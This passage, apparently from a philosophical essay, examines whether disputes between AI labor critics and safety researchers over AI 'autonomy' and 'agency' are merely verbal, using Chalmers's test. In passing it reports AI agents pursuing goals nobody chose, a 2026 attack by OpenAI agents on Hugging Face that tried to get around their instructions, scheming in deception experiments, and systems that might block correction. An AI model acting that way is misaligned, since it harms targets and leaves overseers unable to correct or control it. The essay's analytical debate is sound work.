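Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that a robot's goal always leads back to a human designer's choice, even if other machines designed the robot. This is hard to dispute as a claim about causes, but designers can choose how to train a system without choosing the goal it ends up with. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin, but after they moved the coin, the agent kept running to a spot that none of them had chosen as its goal.

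Andreas Matthias imagined a harder case for Johnson and Verdicchio, in which Sony's robot dog, AIBO, learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. Matthias thought that nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody would be responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog a power-saving goal and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. That is a good answer about responsibility, and it brings them close to Omohundro, who also describes harm caused by a goal that somebody left incomplete. His robot kills because its formula for ranking outcomes contains nothing that counts against murder.

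The two sides still disagree about how hard it is to write a complete list of things a system should avoid. For a robot dog in an apartment, the list is fairly short. For an agent with a browser, it could be endless. In his 2016 post on Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro said he had seen no evidence that specifying safe goals is extremely hard, but warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behavior in a more complicated form. Johnson and Verdicchio treat an omission as negligence, which implies that a careful designer would have noticed it. Unlike better terminology, experiments could test that assumption.

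### Two ways to mishear the labor argument

In the same post, Omohundro listed the objections he had faced. Some audience members had shouted at him that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others had told him that he was anthropomorphizing, or that his reasoning applied only to systems that evolved. He wrote that "there have even been arguments that autonomy is just a 'myth'."

He did not say who had argued this. David Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves: Robotics and the Myths of Autonomy* had appeared a few months earlier, and Johnson and Verdicchio cite it for its examples of how closely people and machines work together in the deep sea and in space. If Omohundro had arguments of that kind in mind, he mistook a claim about the people around a machine for a denial of what the machine could do. A safety researcher could accept everything said about the people who support an underwater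 robot and still hold the conditional claim about staying on.

Labor critics sometimes invite the misreading. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, Williams, Miceli and Gebru urge researchers and journalists to stop telling stories about "fully autonomous machines with human-like agency". In the next sentence, they point out that underpaid laborers around the world built these machines. If they mean the second sentence as a reason for the first, the argument fails, because a machine can act autonomously even though people built it, just as a surgeon can operate independently even though others taught her.

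The rest of their essay suggests that they don't think labor makes such machines impossible. They write that Amazon's warehouse workers and drivers supply data for robots and self-driving cars that the company "may one day use to replace them". That worry makes sense only if machines could someday work without them. They do call the idea of superintelligent machines with their own agency "far from reality", but that was a judgment about technology in 2022, and they offer no evidence for it from image labeling. Their main complaint about stories of superintelligent machines is that these stories distract people from the workers.

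Nemer and Sobral question several claims at once when they criticize the narrative of AI as "autonomous, intelligent, and self-sufficient". The ghost workers and fact-checkers they describe show that AI products are not self-sufficient, and those who work during run time show that some products are not operationally independent. But the involvement of these workers doesn't show how intelligent a product is. In the trailer for the documentary *In the Belly of AI*, which Democracy Now! broadcast in August 2026, Uma Rani says that all kinds of AI "need humans behind them, an army of workers". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicts in the same trailer that some robots will kill humans. Both could be right, since a robot that depends on human workers could still kill people.

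Williams and Miceli avoid the problem in their essay for the Social Science Research Council by attributing "any present or future harms caused by AI" to deliberate human decisions. They allow that the harms may occur and hold the people who made those decisions responsible. But "deliberate" is too strong for the July attack, since OpenAI did not decide that its agents should attack anyone.

### The pause letter and its critics

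On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

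Three days later, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the letter had cited, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR (2023) called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. The reply was fair, since the letter had used the word "minds". But people could also lose control of a system without a mind, so denying that the systems have minds doesn't answer the question about control.

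DAIR also objected that talk of this kind "misattributes agency", because accountability lies with the builders and not with their artifacts. Agency here means accountability for what happens. A company can be accountable for a system that chose its own route to a harmful result, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. DAIR's further complaint, that the letter's language exaggerates what automated systems can do, is a factual claim about capability and directly conflicts with the letter.

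DAIR's statement lists worker exploitation as one of three harms that the letter left out, along with a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. DAIR does not argue that AI must be harmless because people work behind it. Emily Bender, one of the paper's co-authors, carried the criticism further with the sociologist Alex Hanna in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which treats predictions of AI doom and promises of AI abundance as two forms of the same hype. Calling a prediction hype means saying that the evidence for it is poor, and counting the people who labeled the data would not show whether it is.

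### Whose harms come first

The critics' most important disagreement with the letter is about priorities. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," said Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She accused the letter's supporters of promoting priorities that suited them by taking questionable ideas for granted.

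Suppose a government can afford ten new inspectors. It could send them to outsourcing firms to check what data workers earn, or to AI companies to check how developers contain their agents. Two officials might agree on how every product works and what every word means but still disagree about where to send the inspectors, because one gives more weight to harm that people already suffer and the other to harm that would be far worse if it happened.

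The critics also claim that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from exploitation. This could be false, since alarm about AI might lead governments to hire more inspectors of every kind. Neither DAIR nor Williams and colleagues measure whether coverage of one subject reduces coverage of the other. Someone could do so by counting news stories or parliamentary questions about each over several years.

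Unsanctioned action by AI systems has become a present harm since 2023, though on a scale nowhere near the loss of a civilization. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist in 2023. The critics can still argue that low pay hurts far more people today, but they can no longer call everything that worries safety researchers hypothetical.

Williams and colleagues argue that companies would spread harmful technologies more slowly if the law stopped them from exploiting workers, because spreading them quickly would no longer make business sense. If they are right, people who signed the letter to slow AI down have a reason to support higher wages for annotators. How much a company would slow down depends on the share of its costs that goes to data work. The effect might be large for a small content-moderation firm and very small for a laboratory that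 spends most of its money on chips.

### Tool or agent

The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it "can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself" and could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this way of thinking mistaken. She holds that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct and reflect on itself, and that current machines cannot do this.

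Harari uses "agent" to mean something close to a self-directed system, while Margaryan uses it to mean something close to a person. One of her requirements is forethought, but she does not say whether that means looking several moves ahead, which a chess program does, or consciously imagining the future, which it does not. So her requirements don't show that a system couldn't do what Harari fears.

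Margaryan proposes that AI should remain a tool "firmly under human control". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want something similar, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act, and they fear that companies are building something else. Margaryan also warns that people may become so dependent on AI tools that their agency shrinks. So even on her account, people could lose power to something that isn't an agent.

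### Chalmers's test

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a way to check how much of a dispute like this is about words. He starts from a story by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and a group of people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The answer is yes if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and no if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once the group distinguishes these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

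Definitions are often hard to state, so Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and its synonyms. The parties then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if reasonable parties who agreed on whether it was true would then agree on the original sentence too. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they don't, it probably was, unless the language has no other words for the subject, as might happen with "good". The result applies only to those parties, since a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair and real for another.

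If neither side could use the words "autonomous", "autonomy", "agent" and "agency", Rani and Williams of the ILO would write that people label data for AI systems, moderate content and advise cars, often for low pay, while companies play down the workers' part. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would write that companies are trying to build systems that plan and act toward goals across most human tasks, and that people may be unable to stop them. These two statements don't contradict each other, though other pairs do.

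| Parties | What they seem to dispute | What they still dispute after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Rani and Williams; Bengio, Cohen and colleagues | Whether AI systems are autonomous | Nothing in these two statements |
| Johnson and Verdicchio; Omohundro | Whether a chess robot could turn on its owner | How easily careful designers can rule out harmful means |
| Margaryan; Harari | Whether AI is an agent | How likely people are to keep control of it |
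| DAIR; the pause letter | Whether companies are building powerful minds | What future systems could do, and which harms come first |
| Lee; Cotra | When AI could do without people | The same question, since they share a definition |

The result for DAIR and the letter depends on whether some sentence passes Chalmers's test. One candidate is "Within 20 years, an AI system could prevent its makers from correcting it." If both sides came to think this was false, the signatories would lose their main reason for asking about loss of control. If both came to think it was true, DAIR could no longer call the danger imaginary. In either case they could still disagree about priorities, so that is a separate disagreement.

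Chalmers recommends repeating the procedure when another suspicious word turns up, and he notes that people can also agree merely in words. "Control" is such a word. Almost everyone in these exchanges would accept that AI should remain under human control. Safety researchers mostly mean that somebody can stop or correct the system. Labor critics also ask which humans are in control. Williams and colleagues describe an app that scores Amazon's delivery drivers for violations. Amazon had complete control over the app and the drivers had none. Drivers buckled their seat belts behind their backs so that they could keep up with the schedule without the app detecting it.

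Some disputes about words still matter, and Chalmers gives as examples disputes over words in laws and contracts and over words such as "torture" that carry a judgment. Disputes over "autonomous" also matter if the critics are right that the word leads buyers and lawmakers to overlook workers. Rani and Williams can accept every fact in a robotaxi advertisement and still have good reason to object to the word.

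*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* notes that calling a dispute merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because it implies that careful people have been arguing about nothing. In most of the pairs in the table, the two sides still have something to argue about.

### Autonomy as something people grant

Some social scientists would reject the way the test divides up the subject. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency arises between people, when they treat someone or something as answerable for what it does, and is not a property that a machine has more or less of. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's statement that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". They also draw on a 2016 essay on autonomous weapons, in which Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber argue that autonomy is an effect of how people talk and of how they arrange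 people and machines, not an intrinsic capacity of any entity.

On this view, measures such as operational independence and self-direction repeat the mistake of AI researchers, who look inside the machine for something that lies in its relations with people. Timaite and Castelle, who examined six definitions from the 1990s, fault Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for borrowing definitions from AI research uncritically. In all six, an agent controls its behavior and can plan it, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any obligation to others. To test whether AI systems have become agents in the full sense, Timaite and Castelle propose asking, for example, whether a user would blame one for a failure, or give it a gift and expect something in return.

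Studies of laboratories lead to a similar view. The Just Tech essay on the humanoid robot and its bottle cap cites Miller and Hauser's *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* (2024), whose title presents autonomy as something people bring about. The essay describes machine autonomy as a performance, and its author thinks asking whether machines are really autonomous misses the more important question of whose work makes them look that way.

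The audience treated the robot that hugged a speaker on stage as acting by itself, but an operator with a headset was moving its arms. If autonomy were only what people attribute to a machine, the audience could not have been wrong, and the critics would have had nothing to expose. The critics' exposé therefore depends on a fact about who was controlling the robot, which anyone could have checked by asking the operator to take off the headset.

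The same kind of check works for each of the four properties, and none of the checks requires deciding whether the system is an agent. To test operational independence, someone can send the staff home and see whether the task fails. To test self-direction, someone can put an obstacle in the system's way, such as locking the files that a coding agent has been editing. The level of autonomy depends on the rules about who approves what, which an auditor can read. To test self-sufficiency, someone can count the people who supply power, parts and repairs.

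Much of the relational view is compatible with this. Operational independence already describes a relation between a system, a task and the people who might help, and people assign levels of autonomy. Timaite and Castelle point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate, and nobody could have predicted either decision from the software alone. They also credit agents with "flexibility", which includes controlling and planning behavior, and find current language models lacking in it. In judging what the models can do, they too assess the machine as well as the people around it.

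Timaite and Castelle criticize safety research more sharply. They compare some deception experiments to divination, because the researchers assume an agent before they start looking for one. In these experiments, researchers tell a model that it wants to achieve something, then report that it schemed to achieve it. The objection is fair when the prompt supplies the motive, since such a test shows what a model can do on request but little about the goals it has without such a prompt. It applies less well to the July attack, in which the agents were trying to get around their instructions, and more to METR's list of the agents' apparent motives, which an AI model assigned after reading the agents' own accounts. It does not apply to the messages the agents exchanged, because their content doesn't depend on what anyone calls the systems that sent them.
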